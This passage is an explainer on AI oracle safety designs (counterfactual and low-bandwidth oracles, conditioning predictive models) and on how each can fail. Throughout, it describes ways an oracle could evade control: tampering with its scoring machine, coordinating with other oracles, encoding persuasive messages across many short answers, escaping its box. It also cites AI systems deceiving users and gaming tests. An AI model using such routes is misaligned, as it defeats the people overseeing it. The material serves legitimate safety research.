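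Kosoy described a more deliberate version in her comment on John_Maxwell's post. A predictor might consider many hypotheses about the world, some of which are themselves agents with goals. Such an agent could make accurate predictions until the predictor relied on it, then make a false one designed to cause irreversible changes. The predictor would then lower its confidence in that hypothesis, but the changes might already have happened. This explains how an unwanted goal could survive training, but not how likely training is to produce one.

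Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to assume that a trained system will do only what its developers intended. This evidence includes Gemini's trivial tests, the chatbots that became less accurate when researchers selected their replies for persuasiveness, and GPT-6.1 Astra's deception of its users.

None of these systems was a pure predictor, and unwanted behaviour doesn't prove that a model has a goal. A model may write trivial tests because that habit earned rewards, without comparing strategies or pursuing a high score in any other setting. Researchers could test for a more general aim by asking a predictor many questions that each have two self-consistent answers. If it kept choosing the answer with the better expected score, even when they changed the wording and made the less likely outcome the more predictable one, that would be evidence that it was optimising its score. An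 honest predictor might also favour one answer for an unrelated reason, so the researchers would have to vary the questions enough to rule that out.

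## An oracle that answers as if nobody will read the answer

Training on past data avoids rewarding a forecaster for its influence, but the data go out of date, and they come from a time when nobody relied on the forecaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that keeps learning from new events and still gets no reward for influencing them. They call it a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, even though somebody usually does.

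They started from a design that is safe but useless, in which the operators always switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. That oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, but it gains nothing by being right either. The counterfactual oracle has a reason to be right, which applies only when its answer stays hidden:

1. A person asks for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year.
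2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. This event, called an erasure, has a small probability ε.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

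The oracle now gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because the answer can persuade someone only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

### Why the best answer is the unread value

Suppose the designers use squared error, so the reward after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)². Before the draw, the expected reward for an answer *o* is

ε × E[−(*F* − *o*)² | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0.

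The second term is zero whatever the oracle answers, and ε does not depend on the answer, so only the expected score after an erasure matters. Let *m* be E(*F* | erasure), the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the answer, and let *v* be the variance of *F* in that case. The expected score after an erasure is then

−(*o* − *m*)² − *v*.

An answer that nobody reads changes neither *m* nor *v*, so this oracle cannot improve its score by making the outcome less uncertain, as an ordinary forecasting oracle can. It can only reduce the first term, which it does by answering *m*. If 10 per cent of banks like the one in question suffer a run when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle answers 10 per cent, even if a published forecast of 98 per cent would have come true.

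The derivation assumes that the oracle cannot influence the draw. If it could, it would have a reason to prevent erasures, because its score is always zero without an erasure and, being based on squared error, never above zero with one. Adding a large bonus to every score given after an erasure would leave the best answer unchanged but would give the oracle a reason to cause erasures instead.

The method also works for several questions at once, with the scores added together. A question such as "Which party will win, and how likely is that?" needs a different scoring rule, because under squared error the oracle could name a party with no chance, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of rules that prevent this. One gives a score of 2*o* − *o*² if the named party wins and −*o*² if it loses, where *o* is the reported probability. An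 oracle that names a party with a true chance of *q* does best by reporting *q*, and its expected score is then *q*². Naming a party with a 50 per cent chance gives an expected score of 0.25, and naming one with a 30 per cent chance gives only 0.09, so the oracle names the favourite.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on profit forecasts for 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. When the oracle publishes it, investors and customers react, and the company makes 70 per cent of the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erasures.

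Company 20 makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, so the oracle learns to answer 6. When people read this answer, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which comes true when people read it, is 10.5, the solution to *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*. An oracle scored on published forecasts would announce 10.5, and the company would earn that amount, 75 per cent more than with no forecast.

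The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, each of which ended up too low by 30 per cent of the company's unread profit. Anyone who judged the oracle by its public record would think it was a poor forecaster, although it perfectly predicted what would happen if nobody read its forecasts. The experiment illustrates this difference but does not test safety, because a network that only matches 26 companies to 26 numbers could not manipulate anyone.

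The design does not need a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, applies it to a system that only predicts its next observation. Each erasure adds a special marker to the system's record, and the developers always ask for the best prediction assuming that the marker comes next. They can also ask for a prediction without that assumption and compare the two. For company 20, the predictions would be 6 with the assumption and 10.5 without it, and the gap shows how much the oracle could influence the result.

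### Incentive without ability, and ability without incentive

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what affects what. It has separate symbols for the agent's decisions, for the rewards it tries to maximise and for everything else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, proved a rule for reading incentives from such a drawing. Once you remove from the drawing any information the agent has no use for, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. Whether the agent is able to control it depends instead on whether a chain of arrows leads to it from the agent's decision.

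An ordinary forecasting oracle's answer can affect the state of the world, which affects the oracle's reward. For the counterfactual oracle, one of these two causal links is always missing.

| Situation | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasting oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, erasure | No | Yes |

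The oracle can influence events only when people read its answer, but it has an incentive to do so only when the answer is erased. This argument depends on the diagram having an arrow for every real influence. Everitt and colleagues warn that a diagram may only approximate the real situation, and mention that people have made the video game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A designer who drew a diagram of that game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the game's program.

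Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the oracle differently, with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the copy in which nobody reads it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, turns this picture into a design. His oracle learns a model of the real world from its observations. It then makes an altered version of the model, in which people always see a blank screen, and looks for the answer that best predicts what happens there. It displays that answer on the real screen, so no real answers have to be erased.

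The drawback is that the oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no examples of this. Holtman treats Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as one way to collect this information. Another is to use records of people who received an answer to some other question, since a hospital learns as little about its beds from a forecast of wheat prices as from a blank screen. But people who expected an answer might find a blank screen alarming, and those records would not show that reaction.

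### Questions that a machine can score

After an erasure, the automatic system has to find the true answer without help from the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure, so the doctors have to commit to running a trial even when they have received no advice.

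Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, and shows how far people can stretch this limit. For example, a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects could promise that, after an erasure, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their results. The funder could then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum over some future period. After an erasure, a program would compare the prediction with the posts that readers rated highest. The entrant noticed that the oracle might find text that fooled this program, in which case people would need a simpler measure of similarity.

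A simple way of scoring answers may not be enough either. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai argued that an oracle could not cheat if a secure program just calculated the distance between its stored answer and the true one. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable enough oracle might tamper with. Dai then pointed out that training could produce an oracle that tries to be close to the true answer or one that tries to get a good score from the machine, and that the two would behave identically until one of them had a chance to tamper. Even the first might try to change the true answer to match its own if it found a way out of its box. Dai concluded that the design needs an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence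 it may have, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Erasures also make training slow. Rubi and Johannes note that the oracle learns from only a small share of its questions. If that share is 1 per cent, then 10,000 training examples require a million questions, and 10,000 people never get an answer.

In return, the developers get a guarantee that past data cannot give them. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that an oracle that does well on the answers used for training must also do well in general. The draw happens after the oracle has answered, so if the oracle cannot predict the draw, those answers are a fair sample of all its answers. But this guarantee covers only average performance. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being erased, there is a 99 per cent chance that people will read the oracle's first dangerous answer.

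### When another oracle is still talking

People whose answer has been erased will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them to put the same question to a second oracle, because the first one could anticipate it. Suppose that after an erasure everyone asks a second oracle about company 20 and reads its answer of 6. The company then makes 7.8, so the first oracle, which predicts what happens after its own erasure, answers 7.8. When that answer isn't erased, people read it and the company makes 8.88. If people always had another oracle to ask, the answers would rise to 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

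Rubi and Johannes expect people to break this rule without noticing, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. The answers could then reveal much of what was erased.

Two companies could also cause the problem even if each follows its own rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but knows that people will see the other's. The table shows what the oracles would answer in the company example if investors react to whichever forecast they can see, or to the average if there are two, and each oracle has a separate 1 per cent chance of erasure.

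| Arrangement | Forecast for company 20 | Profit after publication |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle, nobody asks again | 6 | 7.8 |
| People ask a second oracle after an erasure | about 7.8 | about 8.9 |
| Two oracles with separate erasures | about 10.4 | about 10.4 |
| Two oracles with the same erasures | 6 | 7.8 |

With separate erasures, the design loses almost all its effect, even though each oracle works as specified. In an uncertain market with several self-consistent forecasts, the two oracles could settle on a harmful one. A commenter on Dai's post suggested the fix in the last row, where everyone uses the same random draw. This would require rival companies to coordinate, and probably rival governments too.

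The same repair would help against deliberate cooperation. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people still read the other's, which might contain disguised instructions for building a machine that raises the first oracle's score. The first could do the same for the second in its own published answers. Neither gains directly from helping, so they would do this only if each treated its own choice as evidence of what the other would choose. With shared erasures, neither could help the other at the only times when help would matter.

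Rubi and Johannes also consider asking the oracle to predict a world in which nobody can build oracles. This would remove the problem, but nobody knows how to train for it, because no random draw can produce such a world. The predictions might also be of little use, since that world would be so different from ours. A more modest suggestion is to have the oracle assume that people receive a fixed set of probabilities from a much simpler system.

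### What people do when the answer is missing

People may react to an erasure. Suppose a hospital manager asks how likely it is that the hospital will run out of beds in January. If the answer is missing, the manager hires ten temporary nurses to be safe, and the chance of a shortage is 3 per cent. The oracle therefore answers 3 per cent, which is correct for the case where nobody reads it. But a manager who reads it feels reassured and hires nobody, and the chance of a shortage rises to 40 per cent.

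The manager could instead ask how likely a shortage would be if the hospital hired nobody. But the manager would then have to hire nobody after an erasure, accepting a 40 per cent risk of a shortage to keep the oracle's answers accurate. Sharing erasures among all oracles makes these reactions harder to predict, because a day when nobody can read any oracle's answers is much stranger than a day when one oracle's answers are missing.

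Some entrants in the contest worried about a more exotic danger, that an oracle might pass on text written by a hostile AI in the future. One had suggested that people promise to watch events for a week after an erasure, and then write the message that would have been most useful to them at the start of that week. The oracle would predict this message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The entrant then realized that a hostile AI that took control during such a week could write the message itself. An oracle that predicted the message accurately would deliver the AI's text to people on an ordinary day, when no erasure had happened. If people used an oracle every week, each message could include the one from the week after, and an AI that arose years later could send text back along the chain.

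When another participant noted that this danger seemed to depend on such chains, the entrant agreed and suggested a way to break them. After an erasure, people would stop using oracles for the length of time the erased forecast covered, and "erasure insurance" would help compensate clients who had to wait. This would not stop a hostile AI that arose within a single forecast period, though such an AI would also have to be willing to spend effort in its own world to gain power in another.

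### An accurate answer about a different world

The counterfactual oracle has no reason to prefer harmful answers or to avoid them. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, but a published forecast of 20 per cent would frighten depositors enough to raise the chance to 60 per cent. The oracle answers 20 per cent. If a run follows, depositors lose their savings even though the oracle did not choose that number to cause one. The design also does not prevent people from misusing correct answers.

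Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the more basic objection that anyone who has read the answer knows it rests on a false assumption, that nobody will read it. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, he writes, the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong had admitted much the same in the rules of his contest, where he warned that the answer might not mean anything real to us. An investor who reads that company 20 will make a profit of 6 wants to know what it will make now that other investors have read the forecast too, which is 7.8. The investor could work this out from the forecast only by knowing how strongly everyone reacts to it, and people usually consult an oracle because they lack that kind of knowledge. Heitzig would rather have an oracle take its readers' reactions into account and report a set of probabilities chosen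 by a fixed rule.

A warning, though, should describe what will happen if nobody hears it. Holtman observes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want predictions that turn out to be false because someone acted on them. In the earlier pandemic example, where the government imposes social distancing if the forecast is above one half, no public forecast is correct. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. If the chance of many infections would then be 90 per cent, it reports that figure, the government imposes social distancing, and few people fall ill. The forecast was worth publishing because it described an outcome that the government could then prevent.

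Heitzig's objection is much stronger when readers want to know what to do, not just whether to worry. If the oracle tells a city's drivers that the main road will be jammed and the river road clear, they all take the river road and get stuck there. The forecast would have been right if nobody had read it, but it was bad advice. The city could do better by asking how long journeys would take if road signs sent half the drivers each way. It would have to put up those signs after every erasure, so that the oracle had a real result to predict.

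## An oracle limited to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick its answers from a list that people wrote in advance. People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. The basic idea is older than their paper. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) includes yes-or-no answers among earlier proposals for controlling an oracle.

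The funder in Armstrong's *Contest* could also use this design. The oracle names one team from a list of AI safety projects, and the funder pays that team and another chosen at random. Judges compare the two teams' work after a year. The oracle gets its reward if the team it named did better.

### Safe as text, dangerous as advice

The design assumes that no permitted answer is dangerous by itself. The designers don't need to know which text would lead someone to release the oracle if they are confident that no answer as short as "yes" or "team 14" could persuade anyone to release it.

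The reward must also depend on only one question. If it covered many questions, the oracle could use a harmless answer to prepare for later ones, and checking each answer separately would no longer be enough. People therefore ask one question, wait for the result, give the reward and end the session before asking another.

An answer whose text is harmless can still be dangerous to follow. One entrant in the contest suggested that people list several courses of action, follow the one the oracle picks, and later reward the oracle according to how good the judges think the consequences were. Another participant imagined that a hostile AI was about to appear and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle would recommend a different action if the hostile AI would then take over and give the oracle the maximum reward. This could happen even if the list had only two answers and the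 oracle's reward covered only that question.

In another entry, the oracle would choose up to seven ingredients for a new material and the percentage of each. People would then auction the rights to the material, and the oracle would get a higher score for a higher price. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could invent something so dangerous that governments would bid against each other to keep others from getting it. In both cases, the danger comes from what people do with the answer and how they score it, so checking the list for suspicious messages would not reveal the danger.

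### When the best answer stays the best

The low-bandwidth oracle can still make a prediction come true by announcing it, because people read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if publishing an answer does not change which answer is best. Let *g*(*i*) be the score answer *i* would get if nobody read any answer, and let *r*(*i*) be the change in that score when the oracle announces answer *i*. The oracle picks the answer with the highest *g*(*i*) + *r*(*i*). The question is top answer preserving if that answer also has the highest *g*(*i*).

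A question about the worst bug in a finished program can meet the condition, because naming a line of code does not put a bug there. A question about which of four beaches will be quietest on Saturday may not meet it, because if the city publishes the answer, people will go to that beach and it will no longer be quiet.

In one of Armstrong's sample entries, the oracle is given a list of a thousand companies and picks the one whose shares will rise by the largest percentage over a week. Suppose the list has only three companies, and the oracle's reward is the percentage gain of the one it picks.

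| Company | Gain if nobody reads an answer | Extra gain if the oracle names it | Gain if named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | **6%** | 0.5 points | 6.5% |
| Medium | 5% | 0.8 points | 5.8% |
| Small | 3% | 5 points | **8%** |

The large company would be the best investment if nobody read the answer, but the oracle names the small one because its shares react more to being named. The answer comes true, since the small company then gains more than the other two. Without an answer, the large company leads the small one by 3 points, but being named helps the small company by 4.5 points more than it helps the large one. If the 4.5-point difference were below 3 points, the oracle would name the large company and the question would meet the condition.

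Armstrong's entry scores the oracle on the chosen company's rank instead of its gain. In this example, either the large or the small company would finish first if named, so an oracle certain of these figures would have no reason to prefer the small one. An uncertain oracle would choose whichever company was more likely to finish first if named, which could still be the one whose shares react most.

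Share prices do react in this way. *Market Madness?* (2012) examined companies that Jim Cramer recommended for the first time on his television programme *Mad Money*. Overnight, their shares rose by an average of over 3 per cent more than would otherwise be expected. The jump was largest for small companies whose shares were hard to trade, and it reversed over the next few months. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, found an average gain of 4 per cent in the two days after *The Wall Street Journal* published analysts' picks. Liang (1999), in *Price Pressure*, found that the effect of the same column reversed within fifteen days, and that investors who followed the picks lost 3.8 per cent on average.

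An oracle scored after a week could therefore get credit for the jump and avoid the reversal. Scoring it after six months would remove much of this advantage, but people would have to wait six months before asking another question. In Armstrong's entry, the programmer instead tries to keep the reaction small by investing discreetly, which might work for one investor but would not for a service with a million users. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven language models consistently favoured certain shares, such as Apple and Microsoft, and warned that this could concentrate money in a few companies. This preference does not show that the models were exploiting their influence. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, found that chatbots' stock recommendations contained basic financial misconceptions and outdated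 or invented information, though the chatbots could beat the market with enough human guidance.

### Counting the possible messages

A bit is the amount of information in one answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can form four different messages, and *k* answers can form 2ᵏ, so twenty can form 1,048,576.

A user can easily get around this limit by asking a series of questions. Someone who wants a program for breaking into a bank's computers could ask whether its first bit is 1, then whether its second bit is 1, and so on. A program of 1,000 bytes would take 8,000 questions, which another program could ask automatically. The user would then have a text that nobody had approved, even though each answer was on the approved list.

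In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Christiano describes how a yes-or-no system could control an autonomous agent. Before each step, the agent asks which of two actions its user would choose after thinking about the situation at great length, then takes the more probable one. Any longer action is a series of these choices. Christiano presents this as a possible way to build a useful agent, but it also shows that limiting each answer does not limit what a series of answers can do.

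A long list also weakens the safety argument. Armstrong considers it low-risk to ask an oracle which of his friends will surprise him most, partly because choosing among so few people gives it only "three bits or so of optimisation power". But his funding example has a million projects, so a single answer contains about as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers. Checking each project for one minute would take a person more than eight working years.

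A question about the recipe for a new material has far more possible answers. If the oracle chose seven ingredients from a list of 1,000, in whole percentages that added up to 100, it could give more than 10²⁶ recipes. People could never check them all, even though they could read the list of ingredients in an afternoon.

### Two halves of a dangerous answer

Several oracles can get around the limit together. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 32 answers. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half comes from a list of 32 answers that the designers have checked, but they haven't checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways the halves can combine. Similarly, bleach and ammonia can each be used safely alone but produce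 a toxic gas when mixed.

Whether this is dangerous depends on when the designers can check the answers. Suppose two oracles are asked how to set ten switches to open a safe, with each setting five. If a light comes on when the first five are right, people can test the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before they ask the second. Neither oracle's reward then depends on the other's answer. But if the only test is whether the safe opens, people can't reward either oracle until they have combined the answers. The oracles could instead give two halves of a message that persuades people to release them, and both would get a higher reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into small parts and check one at a time.

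Separate rewards may not be enough if the oracles can predict each other. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) proposed getting a long mathematical proof from many hostile AIs, one bit at a time. Each AI gives its proof to a checking program, which reports only whether the proof is valid and begins with the requested digits. People release the AI if it succeeds and destroy it if it fails. They first find the length of the shortest proof an AI can supply, then determine the proof's digits one by one, always trying 0 before 1. This should produce the first proof of that length in numerical order, so the AIs would have no choice about which proof people receive.

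Suppose the two shortest proofs are 0110, which is harmless, and 1011, which contains a hidden message. People ask the first AI for a proof that begins with 0. If it supplies 0110, later questions lead to that proof. But if it withholds the proof and accepts destruction, people move on to proofs that begin with 1, and the remaining AIs can lead them to 1011.

Christiano argued that no AI would make this sacrifice, because each would care most about its own release and no later AI could repay it. Commenters replied that AIs with similar reasoning might all follow the same plan, even those that lost by it. Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Although his checking program could guarantee that every proof was valid, the AIs could still choose together which valid proof people would read.

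### One oracle and many questions

An argument on an online forum has a similar conclusion about a single oracle that only answers yes or no. In this argument, the oracle has a long-term aim and knows a procedure that would achieve it. It answers honestly until people trust it. Because any procedure can be written as a series of zeros and ones, the oracle can then gradually encode the procedure in its answers and lead people to carry it out.

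One reader asked why people would ask for a procedure bit by bit, and another replied that someone with bad intentions would. But the oracle doesn't need to spell out a procedure. If a government asks it whether to adopt each of twenty policies, its answers select one of about a million combinations, and ministers who found each answer reasonable might never have considered the combination.

The argument shows that many short answers can have a large effect, but it also assumes that the oracle has a reason to work towards a later result. If the oracle is rewarded for each question separately, it gets no extra reward for building trust with honest answers, or for how its answer about the first policy affects the twentieth. This holds only if people score each policy before asking about the next. If they judge all twenty together after ten years, they have effectively asked one question with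 a million possible answers.

Work by Farquhar and colleagues on short-sighted training supports this reply. In an experiment on a simple grid instead of a language model, an agent earned rewards for moving blocks and could obstruct the camera that its reward depended on. With ordinary training, it obstructed the camera and then scored twice. When they trained it only on immediate rewards, it did not learn this two-step scheme. They also proved that their method gives an agent no incentive to control later rewards.

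Ensuring that a trained oracle cares only about the current question is harder. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well. He answered that designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can limit that goal to the current question and train the oracle accordingly. But, as with other oracles, training may produce a different goal from the one they intended.

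Another reader of *Oracle paper* described a problem that could arise even if the oracle cares only about the current question. The oracle might reason that if it gives a harmful answer, earlier oracles like it probably did too, and that one of them might already be free and about to release it before its session ends. This reasoning works only if a harmful answer is available, so a short list gives some protection, provided that the people who wrote it were right that every answer on it was harmless.

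### Who has to know the answers already

Armstrong acknowledges that the design has drawbacks. People can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify what they mean. They also have to know the candidate answers before they ask. For example, the oracle can save doctors years of trials by picking which of forty existing drugs will work best against a disease, but it can't suggest a drug nobody has thought of, even if that would be the best treatment. The doctors could add "none of these" to the list, but if the oracle chose it, they still wouldn't know what to try instead.

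For some questions, a program can write the list. One contest entry asked for the most serious bug in a piece of software. Each permitted answer paired a location in the code with a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow". Software with 50,000 lines of code and four types of bug would have 200,000 possible answers, or nearly 18 bits. After the oracle picked one, experts would search that location for that type of bug and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug was.

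*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020) announced the two winning entries for this design, which worked in similar ways. Wei Dai's oracle would choose from a list of map coordinates and descriptions, such as "basement" or "browser history", to tell investigators where to look for evidence of a serious crime. They would search the place, and the oracle would get a higher reward if they found evidence of a more serious crime. This might find a murderer, but it would require a police force willing to search people's homes on an oracle's advice.

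The other winner, William_S, suggested having people list lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle would pick one, and the researchers would pick another at random. They would spend the same amount of time on each, then judge which had been more useful. The oracle could help them find a fatal flaw, but only if someone had already listed a line of thought that led to it. A participant who suggested a similar use noted that this would reward the oracle for apparent insight, which might differ from real insight.

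The judges could also favour a choice because they knew the oracle had made it. An entry about ranking a million experiments included a safeguard against this. A program would store the oracle's ranking and select three experiments at random. People would carry them out and rank the results before learning the oracle's ranking.

Researchers already ask language models questions of this kind. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asks a model which of two research ideas will do better on a set of standard tests, using 1,585 pairs whose results people have verified. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models on the same task, and one version gives only the winner. The answer is a single bit, which anyone can check by running both experiments. A laboratory would use such an oracle to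 avoid running both, but it would still have to test some rejected ideas to score the oracle. The funder in Armstrong's example has a similar expense, because half the money goes to a team chosen at random.

Some questions have a short list of answers but no practical way to score them. One entrant asked why people have found no sign of alien civilisations, and listed well-known explanations as the possible answers. Nobody could say when the right answer would become clear, so the designers could not give a reward and end the session.

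A late entrant suggested getting richer answers by having the oracle highlight up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of existing papers and posts to explain a flaw in a plan for a safe AI. People would have written every word, and the oracle could point to an idea that the designers had never connected with their plan. But if the collection had a million paragraphs, the oracle could choose three of them in more than 10¹⁷ ways.

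## A language model asked to predict text from a hypothetical future

A low-bandwidth oracle can only point to answers that people have already written, but a language model can write new ones. The first stage of its training, on existing documents, also does not reward it for influencing anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might use such a model as an oracle. It treats the model as a pure predictor, which takes the start of a document and predicts how the real document would continue. A person describes a situation instead of asking a question, and the model predicts what text would appear in that situation. For example, the person might type the heading of an AI safety paper dated 2035 and let the model write the rest.

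Asking a model to predict text from a hypothetical future is meant to produce research that nobody has done yet. A model that only imitated the people who wrote its training data would be no better than they are, but a model that predicts text might produce what they would write after ten more years of work.

### How conditioning works

Conditioning means recalculating probabilities on the assumption that a particular observation is true. For a language model, the observation is the text in the prompt. In an idealised predictor, it works as follows:

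1. A person supplies the start of a document, such as a title, an author and a date.
2. The model considers which situations could have produced that text. It gives more weight to those that were likely to begin with and likely to lead to the text.
3. For each situation, it estimates how the document would continue.
4. It combines the estimates according to their weights and writes a likely continuation.

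In the second step, the model fills in causes that the person never mentioned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he moved to be near his family. If it also had the information that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there had been an earthquake, and would then predict a very different future.

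The person also controls only what the document looks like, and a prompt that makes a confident paper more likely does not necessarily make a correct one more likely. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that this was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote that it would present a full solution.

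Adding a future date may not work either, because a model that has only seen text from the past may treat a paper dated 2035 as fiction, or as a present-day paper with a false date. Another version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training documents with their real dates and web addresses, so that people could later prompt the model with a future date in the same format.

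### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

When a person asks a language model to predict a paper from the future, the better the paper they ask for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably between two humans in 1990, but by 2022 at least one player was almost certainly a computer. If the AI that wrote the paper is hostile, an accurate predictor will reproduce what it would write, including any attempt to manipulate the reader.

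Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model expects misaligned AI to write 5 per cent of the AI safety papers of 2035. The prompt describes a paper so good that only 1 in 1,000 human papers would match it, compared with 20 in 1,000 of the AI's. The chance that the AI wrote the paper is then

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.51.

Out of 100,000 papers, the AI would write 5,000, of which 100 would be good enough to fit the prompt. People would write the other 95,000, of which 95 would be good enough. The AI would therefore write just over half of the papers that fit the prompt. If the person asked for a quality 200 times more likely in the AI's papers than in people's, the chance that a paper with that quality came from the AI would rise to about 91 per cent.

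These numbers are invented, but researchers could estimate them for a real model by showing it papers of different quality and asking it who wrote each one. Hubinger and colleagues list similar tests among their open problems. They also give an anecdote in which GPT-3.5 wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer."

A predictor can produce dangerous text if it represents the possibility that a hostile AI exists and estimates what that AI would write. This can happen even if the predictor has no goal of its own and its training data includes nothing by a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a human researcher who tries to say exactly what a hostile superintelligence would say. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher is only human. The danger depends on how good the imitation is,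 since a weak model might produce only a clumsy attempt at manipulation.

Entrants in Armstrong's contest had worried about hostile messages from the future, but their scenario required people to promise to write a message after an erasure. Here an ordinary request for a very good paper creates the same risk. The method also seems to work only when people need it least, because the predictions are fairly safe only if hostile AI is unlikely to arise, and in that case the world is fairly safe too. A useful fix therefore has to make the predicted world safer than the real one.

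### Repairs and their costs

The table continues the invented example with three of the repairs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss.

| What the person asks for | Share of papers by misaligned AI | AI papers that are good enough | Human papers that are good enough | Chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outstanding paper from 2035 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | **51%** |
| An equally good paper from next year | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% | **50%** |
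| An equally good paper from 2035, in a world where a disaster halted AI development | 0.5% | 2% | 0.1% | **9%** |
| A fairly good paper from 2035 | 5% | 40% | 20% | **10%** |

Asking for text from a nearer date makes hostile AI less likely, but it also gives people less time to do the research. In the table, these effects almost cancel out. People could divide the research into small parts and request each separately, but more requests mean more chances of a bad result. They also could not safely put one result into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is evidence of a powerful AI.

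A prompt that describes a world without advanced AI avoids the time limit. It might include news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. It might even describe a nuclear war whose survivors include AI safety researchers who keep working for decades. People in the real world could then read the predicted research without going through the war.

But such a world is improbable, and the model may assign a higher probability to another explanation for the reports. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret and faking whatever evidence the prompt contains. If the disaster has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the hostile AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the cases that fit the prompt. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the hostile AI accounts for about 91 per cent. Details that make the predicted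 world safer can also make the description harder to believe. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a hostile AI would not always know what people were going to describe.

Developers could make the model less likely to predict text from a secret superintelligence by training it only on older text, written when one was less plausible, but they would lose everything written since. They could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. But the model could still learn to predict it from a few documents that slipped through, and a hostile AI could get people to write its text for it.

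The simplest repair is to ask the model for less ambitious work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying a series of increasingly ambitious requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more than the model can produce adds danger without benefit. But this gives up the most valuable answers, and no repair in the paper makes it safe to ask for work beyond what any group of people could do. The researchers hope that work below this limit will be enough to help make the next generation of AI safe.

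That plan also depends on everyone being careful. Someone with access to the same model might ask it to predict share prices in the year they plan to retire, and read the answer.

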